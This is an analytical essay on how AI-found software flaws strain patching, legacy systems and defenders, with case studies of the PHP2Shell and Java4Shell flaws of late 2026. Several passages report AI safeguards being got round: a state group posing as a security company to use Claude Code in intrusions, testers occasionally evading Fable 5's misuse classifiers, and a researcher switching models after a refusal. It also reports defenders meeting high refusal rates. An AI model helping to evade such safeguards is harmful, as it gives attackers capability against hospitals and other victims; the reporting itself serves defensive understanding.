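The deadlines become binding on 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive, so nobody yet knows how many agencies will comply. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, requires cloud companies to adopt matching rules by the same date. CISA has already set some very short deadlines. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported one on Tuesday 27 October that gave agencies two days.

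### The outages of November 2026

Faster patching leaves less time for testing. Many people blamed rushed patches for the outages mentioned earlier, which occurred between 12 and 17 November 2026.

Microsoft's Outlook and Teams went down first, on 12 and 13 November. *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the failure disrupted email in more than 70 countries for almost 24 hours, but gives no cause. Also on 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all US flights for about four hours. On 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo had trouble accessing their money, which Chase blamed on a "software bug". Apple Pay, iCloud and the App Store failed the next day after what Apple called an internal update. The National Security Agency's classified network also went down that week.

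The most direct evidence for the patching explanation comes from anonymous sources. Three people familiar with private talks told The Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed the US outages on rushed fixes for flaws found by AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays the report and adds that The Next Web hadn't verified it. A congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were trying to install many patches at once. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also blamed the race to patch.

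Other officials were less specific. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who told lawmakers that the outages were separate and came from "maintenance and technical changes". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said each had a different cause. Both ruled out an attack. Despite the article's headline, neither specifically blamed security patches in these statements, and maintenance includes much other work.

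The FAA's outage is an example of an upgrade that went wrong, although the upgrade was not a rushed patch for a flaw that AI had found. Workers at a site in Arkansas were replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable, and the change sent more data over the network than an older system could handle. In its initial investigation, the FAA also mentioned a new router that its contractor, L3Harris, had been installing there.

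Chase's and Apple's explanations are too vague to settle the question. A software bug could have come from a hurried security fix or from a new feature in the bank's app, and companies update their internal systems for many reasons. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages. Dhar's colleague Arun Sundararajan found the official account more plausible, because AI has helped people find flaws much more than it has helped fix them.

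The cluster may also have been partly chance. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about failing services, received 6.4 million US reports in the week to 17 November, four times the usual number. It recorded four large outages that week, compared with a usual rate of slightly more than one. It counts an outage as large if one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day. But Mark Giles, head of research at Downdetector's parent company, Ookla, told Gioino that the timing looked like "a bit of a coincidence" and that nothing really linked the failures.

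The arithmetic supports Giles. If large outages happen independently at an average rate of 1.1 a week, about one week in 40 should have four or more, which is roughly one such week a year. Downdetector had recorded two weeks with even more large outages during the previous twelve months. Leaving aside the pandemic years, large outages in its US and British data have also become less common since about 2022, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that patching is breaking more and more systems. However, the surge in patches is only a few months old, so its effect might not show in a trend that long. Downdetector also can't identify what causes an outage. And on 17 November it recorded problems at 67 US services, the most of any day that year, compared with the usual 16.

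Rushed patching may therefore have caused some of the failures, most plausibly at the banks and the NSA, but the public evidence doesn't show that it caused all of them. Still, former security officials warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can lead to downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

An organisation with many similar machines can reduce the danger of a faulty patch without waiting weeks. The hospital could patch ten printers in the morning, watch them for a few hours and update the other 390 that night. If the patch is faulty, the hospital loses only ten printers. The FAA could not do this if the whole country's flights depended on the old system that failed.

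## Old infrastructure that cannot be patched quickly

The hospital could patch its printers in stages because an update existed and it had spare printers. Many organisations also depend on legacy systems, which are old hardware or software that is hard or impossible to update. These systems can stay vulnerable for years after their owners learn of a flaw.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies which old systems they most needed to modernise. The agencies named 69, and GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) identifies the 11 in greatest need. These were between 23 and 60 years old, with a median age of 41, and seven had known vulnerabilities.

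### Why known flaws stay open

Suppose the company that made the hospital's printers closes. Parrot's maintainer still releases a patch, but nobody builds it into new printer software. The same thing happens when a manufacturer ends support for a product and stops looking for defects and issuing patches. In February 2026, CISA, the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that hackers working for foreign states were breaking into networks through unsupported firewalls, routers and similar equipment (CISA, *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices*, 2026). In 2025, when attackers were using two flaws in Cisco firewalls, CISA ordered federal agencies to upgrade the ones they meant to keep and disconnect any out of support. Disconnecting isn't always possible. The Environmental Protection Agency has a 51-year-old system on hardware that no manufacturer supports,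 and GAO says the agency can't fix the system's known flaws without modernising it.

Sometimes the source code is missing. Without it and the original compiler, which turns source code into machine code, programmers cannot simply change a line and rebuild the program. Antonio Bianchi, a computer scientist at Purdue University, said many computers in trucks, airplanes and medical devices have this problem, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers aim to improve code patching in embedded systems*.

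Even when engineers have a patch, they may need permission to use it. Aircraft and medical devices have to meet safety standards, and a small change to their software can require repeating some of the tests. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden et al., 2026) lists certification among the reasons organisations haven't rewritten their old code.

Hospitals also can't easily switch equipment off or predict what a patch will break. Andrew Carney, who runs a federal research programme on hospital security, said the software in a single hospital is particularly hard to model. These difficulties leave hospitals open to ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays (Industrial Cyber's *HHS’ ARPA-H launches UPGRADE program to enhance hospital cyber resilience*).

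Some owners also don't know which devices they have. The White House budget office told federal agencies to list their networked devices by September 2024. Two years later, only 15 of 22 agencies had a list, and ten had recorded all the required details, such as each device's software version, according to GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026). Even a complete list might not show which printers contain Parrot.

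### Isolating the system

The cheapest remedy is usually to keep attackers from reaching the flaw. The hospital could move its 400 printers to a separate network that accepts connections only from its own computers. Strangers on the internet could then no longer send messages to Parrot, but an attacker who took over one of the hospital's computers still could.

Isolation also protects against attacks that a patch might not stop. GAO reports that in July 2026 attackers disrupted operations in the water sector by changing passwords on programmable logic controllers, small computers that run industrial equipment. Someone who can log in to a controller may not need a software flaw. AI could make isolation easier by searching network traffic records for forgotten devices and working out which connections each device needs. Mistakes can be serious, because a blocked connection may be one that a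 hospital ward uses once a month.

Firewalls and other edge devices, which connect an organisation's network to the internet, can't be isolated in this way because outsiders must be able to reach them. CISA therefore ordered federal civilian agencies in February 2026 to remove unsupported ones. Agencies had to install any available updates at once, unless that would break something essential, and to find all the devices on CISA's list of unsupported models within three months. The order gives them a year to replace devices that were already out of support and 18 months to replace the others they identified, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. GovCIO's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* describes deadlines spanning 24 months.

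So far, only the deadline for finding the devices has passed. The first replacements are due in February 2027 and the rest in August. The order seems realistic, since it covers one type of equipment and comes with a list of models. But CISA can only encourage hospitals, water companies and state governments to follow it.

### Blocking attacks in front of the system

If a system has to stay connected, its owner can put a filter in front of it, a technique security teams call virtual patching. For Parrot, the filter would read each message and discard any whose number is larger than the length of the word. The printers' software doesn't change, so the hospital can add the filter without restarting them and remove it quickly if something goes wrong.

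An AI system that has found a flaw has identified the messages that trigger it, so it could draft and test the filter's rule. The rule can be wrong in the same ways as a patch. A filter also can't inspect encrypted messages without the key, and it does nothing about flaws that nobody has reported.

Attackers can target the filter itself. Organisations often use a firewall as the filter, and the Cisco devices that attackers broke into in 2025 were firewalls.

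### Patching machine code

An owner without the source code can still change the machine code directly. In 2019 DARPA described how engineers worked out a program's structure by hand, wrote a patch, inserted it and tested the result, with little assurance that the system would keep working. DARPA set up its Assured Micropatching programme to automate this work.

One tool from that programme, VIBES, takes a patch written as ordinary source code and fits it into the existing machine code. It then proves mathematically that nothing else has changed, which gives the owner evidence for recertification, according to Draper's *How to Deal with Legacy Software Vulnerabilities*. The proof doesn't show that the patch itself is good. Given the faulty Parrot patch, which rejects only numbers above 1,000, VIBES could still prove that it had inserted the patch exactly as written.

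DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program* (2025) says such proofs cut the time to test and deploy a patched system from months to days, but doesn't say how many systems that figure is based on. The programme's tools are open-source, and its partners included the engine maker Cummins and two NASA centres.

A university project on cheap internet-connected devices, such as cameras and routers, provides better measurements. In *Match & Mend*, Jänich, Sievers and Kinder (2025) patched known flaws in open-source components without the manufacturer's help. To repair an abandoned printer, they would compile the fixed version of Parrot and compare its machine code, block by block, with the version in the printer. The tool would leave matching blocks unchanged and copy the remaining blocks of the fixed version into the printer's software. It would then correct the memory addresses those blocks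 use, because the code is now in a different place.

The tool fixed 83 percent of the targeted flaws in a benchmark of 108 programs and 96 percent in software from 30 real devices. Those are good results for equipment that would otherwise get no patch, but the method needs a published fix to copy from, so it can't repair code that only the manufacturer ever had. The prototype handles only one family of processors, and somebody still has to extract the software from each device and reinstall it after the repair. Some manufacturers prevent reinstallation by making their devices reject software without the company's digital signature. Jänich and colleagues argue that cheap devices often lack this protection because of the same neglect that leaves them unpatched, so the repaired software can be installed on them.

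These tools rely mainly on program analysis, not language models. AI may contribute most in the steps before and after, such as finding the flaw and testing the repaired device.

### UPGRADE

ARPA-H, the health research agency that co-sponsored the AI Cyber Challenge, is trying to combine several of these methods in a programme for hospitals called UPGRADE. Its four parts are a platform for managing fixes, software copies of hospital equipment known as "digital twins", automatic detection of flaws and automatic development of defences (ARPA-H). A hospital could, for instance, try a patch on the digital twin of an infusion pump while the real pump stays connected to a patient.

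ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* names ten teams, which will share up to $43 million if they meet their milestones. Northeastern University is building digital twins of the devices across a whole hospital system. Galois, a software company, is working on defences that change either the device or the network around it, and Trail of Bits is building an AI system that produces and checks several remedies for each flaw. Four of the ten lead organisations, including Galois and Trail of Bits, also built tools for Assured Micropatching.

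ARPA-H announced the programme in 2024 to secure vulnerable hospital equipment in days instead of months. It has since chosen the teams but has reported no measured results from hospitals. The digital twins of the equipment may be the most useful part because they address the main reason hospitals delay patching, the fear that a patch will break something. They may also be the hardest part to build, since a twin that behaves differently from the real pump could make a dangerous patch look safe.

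### Translating old code into Rust

Apart from isolation, the methods so far deal with one flaw at a time. Rewriting a program in a safer language can remove a whole class of flaws, including those nobody has found. Parrot is written in C, which lets a program read past the end of a word into whatever comes next in memory. Rust, a newer language of similar speed, doesn't normally allow this, though programmers can switch off some of its protections in sections marked "unsafe". If Parrot were in Rust, a request for 5,000 characters would normally make it stop with an error instead of sending the password.

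Memory errors account for about 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities in critical software such as Chrome and Windows, according to *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026). One such error is Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL much like Parrot's. Wallach manages TRACTOR, a DARPA programme to translate C into Rust automatically. He cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines by hand would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line.

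AI has made the first draft far cheaper. Intel, one of TRACTOR's six teams, used Claude Opus 4.6 to translate a version-control program of about 112,000 lines. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) report in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* that the model translated about 4,600 pieces of code at an average of 55 cents each. That comes to roughly $2,500, or about two cents a line.

The result compiled and contained no unsafe code, but one command crashed immediately, and the model had left several file-handling functions as empty placeholders. Intel had withheld the program's tests to find out how hard such a draft would be to repair. Developers spent eight hours fixing it with an AI agent's help, and about $6.50 more on the model. The program then completed its benchmark script without crashing, and the broken command gave exactly the right output. That is impressive for a day's work, but much of the program's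 behaviour remains unchecked.

Translation has worked better on smaller programs. Intel's tool produced translations that passed every test for 75 of 80 TRACTOR test projects, which ranged from 150 to 3,000 lines each. In a separate project, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) translated six real interpreters (programs that run other programs' code) of 6,000 to 23,000 lines. Each translation needed between one and 11 brief interventions by a person, and all six passed the tests supplied with the interpreters.

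A translation can pass its tests and still be faulty. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) ran the published output of eleven AI translators and the original C on the same new inputs and compared the results. Hassnain found faulty translations from all eleven, with 160 defects in total, 93 of them crashes or wrong answers on ordinary inputs. In one translation of a standard program that prints the end of a file, a request for the last three bytes returned the last three lines.

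The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of them, the check never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the fault. Hassnain's tests caught between 20 and 91 percent of deliberately planted bugs, depending on the translator, so the real number of defects is probably higher. Intel's tool wasn't among the eleven, and at least one of them used GPT-4o, a much older model. Newer models will make fewer mistakes, but faults will still get through if the checks don't test the inputs that reveal them.

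TRACTOR's own evaluators at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had a similar experience. One team's translation contained the required safe version of a function, but the program used only an unsafe version. Okhravi and colleagues conclude that human judgement remains essential, and Wallach says that showing a translation is equivalent to the original is harder than producing one. By September 2026 the laboratory had released two sets of tests and three larger projects. TRACTOR is still a research programme and isn't yet replacing software in service.

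*The Great Refactor* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes starting on real software now. A new non-profit would translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030, for about $100 million. That is about a dollar a line, a thousandth of the industry estimate for rewriting by hand but about 40 times what Intel spent per line on its model's first draft. The budget therefore leaves money for checking the translated code, which is where Hassnain's results suggest it should go. The non-profit would start with neglected libraries that many programs share, especially parsers, which read files and messages from outside.

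Microsoft advertised a job with a much more ambitious goal, "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, a software researcher's blog post, warns that executives desperate to move off their old systems will be too ready to believe this is achievable.

Translation into Rust may not help the oldest systems much. It needs the source code, which may be lost. Arvinte and Cornelius say fully safe Rust isn't possible where firmware has to control hardware directly, and some old processors may have no Rust compiler. The two Treasury systems on GAO's list, aged 51 and 59, are written in COBOL and assembly language, not C. Rust programs can also fail. In November 2025, a coding mistake made a Rust program stop, which caused an outage at Cloudflare. Stopping is safer than leaking a password, but it may be no better for a hospital ward. Even after someone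 translates Parrot, the hospital still has to install the new version on its printers.

### Replacing the system

Replacement is the most expensive option, and usually the slowest. In 2019 GAO identified the 10 critical federal systems that most needed modernising, and by February 2025 agencies had finished modernising three. Of the 11 systems on GAO's newer list, the EPA plans to finish replacing its system in December 2028 and the Department of Agriculture in 2031. The Defense Department had no plan for its system, which was the oldest on the list at 60 years. GAO asked Congress to consider requiring such plans, but Congress had passed no law on this by February 2026.

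Money is part of the problem. The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and agencies typically report that about 80 percent of it goes on running existing systems. Replacement projects also go wrong. GAO found that many of 16 critical technology purchases, most of them meant to replace or modernise old systems, were at high risk of security problems, technical problems or overspending. The FAA's outage in November came from replacing only one part of an old network.

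AI translation might lower the cost of replacing systems written in old languages. IBM showed more than two decades ago that large-scale translation from COBOL to Java was feasible, as Okhravi and colleagues note. But an agency would still have to run the old and new systems side by side until it trusted the new one, and the old system's flaws would remain exposed until then.

### Whether AI discovery makes old systems less safe

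Finding flaws faster could harm the owners of these systems. If an AI tool finds Parrot's missing check and the maintainer publishes a fix, a hospital with supported printers can install it. A hospital whose printer maker has closed gets only a public description of how to read its printers' memory. Coordinated disclosure doesn't protect the second hospital, because its printers will never get an update, however long disclosure is delayed.

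The usual reply is that attackers would find the flaws anyway, which is convincing for many old systems. State hackers were already breaking in through unsupported equipment, and seven of the 11 systems on GAO's list had known vulnerabilities. An attacker who can reach one of those systems may have little need for another flaw.

The reply is weaker for an old device with no known flaws, which may have been safe partly because nobody had examined it. Attackers might eventually find a flaw on their own, but publishing it reveals it to them sooner, and also to people who could never have found it themselves.

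Whether to publish should therefore depend on who else uses the code. Parrot also runs in supported products, whose owners need the patch, and attackers can read any open-source patch a maintainer releases. Publication is probably right in that case, even though it puts the abandoned printers at greater risk. If a flaw exists only in an abandoned product, publishing the full details does much less good. The finder could instead name the affected models and supply a rule for filtering out the attack, though even a rule gives attackers a hint. A hospital that could have moved its printers to a separate network would be worse off if the finder said nothing.

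## How soon attackers get and use the same tools

How long an abandoned printer with an unpublished flaw stays safe depends on when attackers can find the flaw with their own AI. Three delays hold them back. A company may limit its best model to selected partners before releasing it to everyone. More time passes before somebody publishes a similar model that anyone can download and run without supervision. Criminals and state hackers also need time to work a new model into their routine. These delays give defenders a head start, the period when they have an AI capability that most attackers lack. The delays can overlap, because an attacker who finds a public model useful doesn't have to wait for a downloadable one.

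### From selected partners to the public

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Anthropic said in May that it was withholding the model from the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. It also said Anthropic had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release.

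A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. The company now considered its safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier it had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. So the first partners had a model of this class to themselves for about two months, and the new partners for a week at most.

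The public didn't get everything the partners had, though. Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. When one flags a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice, according to The Hacker News (2026). SC Media reported that the safeguards blocked every offensive task when testers didn't try to evade them. More than 1,000 hours of attempts to get past them produced a handful of successes. The safeguards should stop most casual misuse, but a patient attacker may need only one method that works for a while.

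The safeguards also hinder defenders. To confirm the flaw in Parrot, a defender has to send the same oversized number an attacker would, so a classifier that is given only the request can't easily distinguish the two. Anthropic admits that harmless requests sometimes trigger its classifiers. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

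Governments can delay access too. The US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a notice from Anthropic. The suspension must have ended or had exceptions by August, when the Apache Software Foundation scanned its projects with Mythos 5.

OpenAI admitted many more people and checked their identities. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began early in 2026, and in April the company said it was expanding it to thousands of individuals and organisations, CyberScoop reported. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes tiers in which stricter verification unlocks more powerful tools. Users in the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced a successor in May, and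 GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August. That month OpenAI also delayed a stronger model, Astra, because it had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests, but the company has since released it.

### Who is left out

Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had only two hundred partners by June, at most about one in a thousand of them. Most hospitals and volunteer maintainers were left out, and they have the least money for other protection. Even an offer of access could be of little use, as Stenberg found when he waited weeks to try Mythos Preview on curl. According to SecurityBrief US, OpenAI considers it neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. OpenAI had a commercial reason to criticise a rival's approach, but small organisations could fairly make the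 same complaint.

Anthropic responds that many of its partners maintain code that others depend on. If a partner fixes a library that runs in thousands of hospitals, those hospitals benefit without using the model. Anthropic also says that its public models already find many flaws, and it lifts some restrictions for security professionals who pass its checks. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), OpenAI lets approved security companies use its models in the services they sell. This could help a hospital that has no security experts of its own.

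This answer is convincing for shared code but weaker for a program that a hospital wrote itself, which no partner is likely to examine. Still, a better search tool does little for an organisation that can't install the patches it already has. Maintainers with more reports than they can read would probably gain more from help checking and fixing flaws than from another way to find them.

### Models that anyone can download

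The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. Nobody can then monitor how people use it or cut off a criminal's access, and users can retrain it to refuse fewer requests.

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. It could happen sooner, since Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate is old for this field and covers general ability, not hacking. It also doesn't include the extra time defenders get when a company shares a model with them before releasing it.

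Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, showed in October 2026 how hard it is to keep hacking skill out of an open model. To limit misuse, it removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. According to The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, but its predecessor had scored only 33 percent, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. This fits Carlini and colleagues' explanation that Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general progress in coding and reasoning. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, seven months after Glasswing began.

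One test score doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro can match Mythos Preview against well-protected software, but an attacker may not need the best model. One company's refusals don't protect anyone for long if another capable model will help. In August, when one model refused to help Madhavapeddy turn a rough description of a flaw into an exploit, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### What the exploitation figures leave out

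The number of flaws used in attacks has not jumped, as it should have if many attackers were already using such models to exploit new flaws. By Dontje's figures, additions to CISA's KEV catalog of exploited flaws grew by 37 percent in a year, while CVEs grew by 105 percent. Rosendahl (2026) adds in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* that KEV additions had already grown by 30 percent the year before, so the rise in 2026 is only a little faster than before AI began finding flaws in large numbers.

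Microsoft's September release shows the same gap. By 20 October, attackers had used three of the 975 flaws it patched. Two were already under attack when the patches came out, so attackers apparently began using only one more in the next six weeks, despite fears that they would study the patches and strike quickly. Such low rates aren't new. Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality* counted 446 flaws used in attacks in 2025, less than 1 percent of those disclosed that year.

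These figures may understate the harm because people often discover attacks late, so the newest ones are missing from the count. About a third of the flaws in Rosendahl's KEV figures for 2026 had CVE numbers from 2025 or earlier. If that pattern continues, many of this year's flaws won't appear in KEV until 2027 or later.

Some exploited flaws may never appear on the list. A state that has found a zero-day has good reason to use it on only a few valuable targets and keep it secret, and a victim who finds the break-in may not know which flaw let the attacker in. The list also counts flaws rather than victims, so one entry could stand for a single failed attack or for thousands of stolen databases.

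The list can also overstate how many flaws attackers have successfully exploited, because CISA's definition of "active exploitation" includes failed attempts, as Greig explains in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (2026). The 37 percent figure could therefore be too high or too low. It is good evidence against a sudden wave of visible attacks using new flaws, but we can infer little from it about what capable states are doing.

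### Attackers' known use of AI

One of the best-documented cases predates Mythos Preview. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The group got past the model's safeguards partly by posing as a security company, a trick that OpenAI's identity checks are meant to make harder. The AI also made mistakes, such as returning passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

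Later reports suggest wider use but give less detail. Headlines that accompany Paganini's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026), an article on the news site Security Affairs, describe intrusions in Canada "likely driven by AI tools", "agent swarm" attacks on banks in Ghana and a server full of payment-card data linked to AI-assisted attacks. Attackers can also use AI for tasks such as writing deceptive emails and sorting stolen files, so these headlines don't show that they are using it to find new flaws.

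Nobody can count such cases reliably. An exploit written by a model may look like one written by a person, and AI companies can monitor only the models they host, so they can't see what criminals do with models downloaded to their own servers. Recorded Future concluded that attackers already use AI to speed up parts of their work, but that AI's exact effect on how soon attacks begin is hard to measure.

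### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, which researchers named PHP2Shell, tested how fast attackers would act on a serious discovery made with AI. PHP runs more than 70 percent of websites by some estimates. The security firm Calif reported the flaws on 11 August. OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Since four organizations found the same flaws, a fifth could have found them and kept quiet.

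A 2024 audit had found one of the flaws, but PHP's developers took no action then, partly because nobody knew how to use it to take over a server. AI helped researchers find a way. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that, according to Wiz's researchers, a single person had done in a week what "would have taken a world-class team months".

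The embargo failed near the end. Rumours spread on 19 October, and Calif mistakenly published a video that revealed more details. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, moved the announcement forward by a day, but the patches were not ready until 21 October. The foundation says one company, Chainguard, released files containing the fix before everyone else could install it. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first known attempts to use the flaws to 17 October, two days before the rumours and four before the patches. Somebody had evidently found the flaws independently or heard about them early.

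Mass attempts to exploit PHP2Shell began soon after the patches came out. On 22 October, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked.

Most of the exploits in circulation worked only in laboratory conditions. Many failed against a standard protection that changes where a program keeps its data in memory, so that an attacker can't easily predict the location. Specialists at VulnCheck found a way round this protection, but said it was far from trivial. Another expert called the quiet period "borrowed time" (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*).

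The first confirmed successful attacks came within days. By 26 October, a researcher had recorded 35 on decoy servers, though he had set up the servers in a way that made the attack easier, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Trail of Bits had reportedly built an exploit that worked against normal servers and kept it private. Two large security companies had withdrawn their claims of successful attacks.

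On 29 October, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, had counted at least six successful attacks. A second company, Dream, described a more serious campaign by a suspected Chinese group that had broken into servers linked to the US government. Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that the campaign had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. The group had adapted its exploit to one company's firewall and needed a second flaw, in Linux, to gain full control.

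The time-to-exploit for PHP therefore depends on whether it counts attempts, which began four days before the patches, or publicly confirmed successes, which came about five days after them. The five-day figure matches Rapid7's 2025 median for the time between a flaw's publication and its entry in CISA's list. Five days weren't enough for most website owners to patch. On 22 October, the scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million on fixed ones. Some of the 41 million may have been safe, because certain suppliers add a fix without changing the version number. But Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

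The alarm itself caused damage, as companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Constantin reported that Japanese banks did the same. A day offline may cost a bank less than a break-in, but attackers can cause that disruption without a working exploit.

### The Java flaw of November 2026

A month later Calif announced a flaw in Java, the language behind much of the software that banks, airlines and telephone companies use. Quang Luong, one of its researchers, found the flaw with AI in an hour and built a working exploit in two more, for less than $200. *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) reports these figures from the company. They don't account for Luong's experience, and he was already working on a different exploit when he came across the flaw, so a beginner with the same model might have spent as much and found nothing.

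Signs of the flaw had been public for months. A user reported unexplained crashes on 9 June, a developer traced their cause in September, and Calif reported the flaw to Oracle, which maintains Java, on 24 October. Patches came out on 17 November, 161 days after the first report, according to CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026). There are no known attacks using the flaw from that period, but an attacker with a good model could have searched public crash reports for this kind of clue.

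The patches set off much less activity than PHP's had. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* that several companies saw probing and attempted attacks within two days, but no confirmed success. From 25 to 29 November, CrowdSec's network of about 16,000 installations recorded only one request that matched its detection rule, from an address it considered safe. CrowdSec sells protection against such attacks, so it had no obvious reason to play down the danger. However, the rule might miss an attack tailored to one target.

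There have probably been few attacks so far mainly because an attacker needs a different exploit for each application that uses Java, as GreyNoise's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938) Activity 2026* (2026) explains. Calif is also withholding the exploits it built until users have had time to update. The delay before attacks increase may shrink quickly if AI can produce each new exploit in a few hours.

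As of 27 November, CISA had not added the Java flaw to the KEV catalog, although companies had reported attempts to exploit it. CISA had added the PHP flaws on 26 October without saying whether any attack had succeeded. The catalog evidently depends on CISA's judgement of the evidence as well as on what attackers do.

### What each side needs besides a flaw

According to Recorded Future, attackers who know about a flaw still have to confirm it, make the exploit reliable, match it to a target and fit it into an attack that is worth the effort. Suppose a thief learns of Parrot's missing check. The hospital's firewall may block strangers from reaching the printers. If the thief gets through, most of the leaked memory will be worthless, and repeated crashes would bring a technician. A stolen password is useful only if it gives access to something the thief can sell or hold to ransom.

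These obstacles explain why attackers ignore most flaws, but they hinder the most dangerous groups least. Ransomware gangs already know how to make victims pay. State hackers don't need a profit and can spend weeks adapting an exploit to one firewall. A flaw too unreliable for mass attacks may still be useful to them, as the PHP campaign suggests.

Defenders have to do work that attackers can skip. Attackers don't need approval, and they rarely care if an attempt breaks something. PHP's developers, by contrast, feared that a fix would stop existing websites from working or force changes to many add-ons written by other people. The few developers with the necessary knowledge were also busy, and work on a fix stopped and restarted over several months. AI could have drafted more candidate patches, but somebody would still have had to decide which websites or add-ons a fix could break.

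Defenders also have to cover more machines than attackers do. An exploit that works on one server in ten can still make money, but a hospital with 400 printers has to patch all of them. In addition, Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, notes that large and small organisations may differ greatly in how quickly they can respond.

Defenders have some advantages. They can read their private code, change a design so that a whole type of attack fails, and add barriers that force an attacker to find several flaws instead of one. The memory protection that stopped most PHP exploits was already in place when researchers found the flaws, and it gave website owners several extra days. The group that attacked the firewalls still needed the Linux flaw, so fixing it would have limited the damage even on a machine without the PHP patch.

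## Models of the race between repair and attack

Barriers such as memory protection give defenders more time, and so does a head start. Simple mathematical models help show how useful that time is and what could cancel its benefit.

### One flaw and a head start

Suppose nobody has noticed Parrot's missing check yet. Defenders would need six months on average to find it, fix it and update the printers, and attackers with the same AI would need the same time on average to find it. (These numbers, like all the others in the Parrot example, are illustrative.) If both sides start today, the defenders have an even chance of updating the printers before attackers find the missing check.

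Now suppose the defenders start six months early. Repairs take six months on average, but some take longer. In the simplest model, the defenders' chance of success in any given week stays the same however long they have been trying. About 37 percent of flaws like Parrot's would then still be open after six months, when the attackers start. From that point each side is equally likely to finish first, so the attackers win half of those races, or about 18 percent of the total, and the defenders win the other 82 percent.

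The general formula follows the same two steps. Let *d* be the rate at which defenders close the flaw, *a* the rate at which attackers find it, and *L* the length of the head start. The flaw survives the head start with probability e^(−dL), where e is about 2.718. The attackers then win the remaining race with probability a/(a+d). Multiplying the two gives the attackers' chance, and the defenders have the rest:

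Chance that defenders close the flaw first = 1 − e^(−dL) × a/(a+d)

| Head start | Attackers as fast as defenders | Attackers ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 9% |
| 6 months | 82% | 67% |
| 12 months | 93% | 88% |

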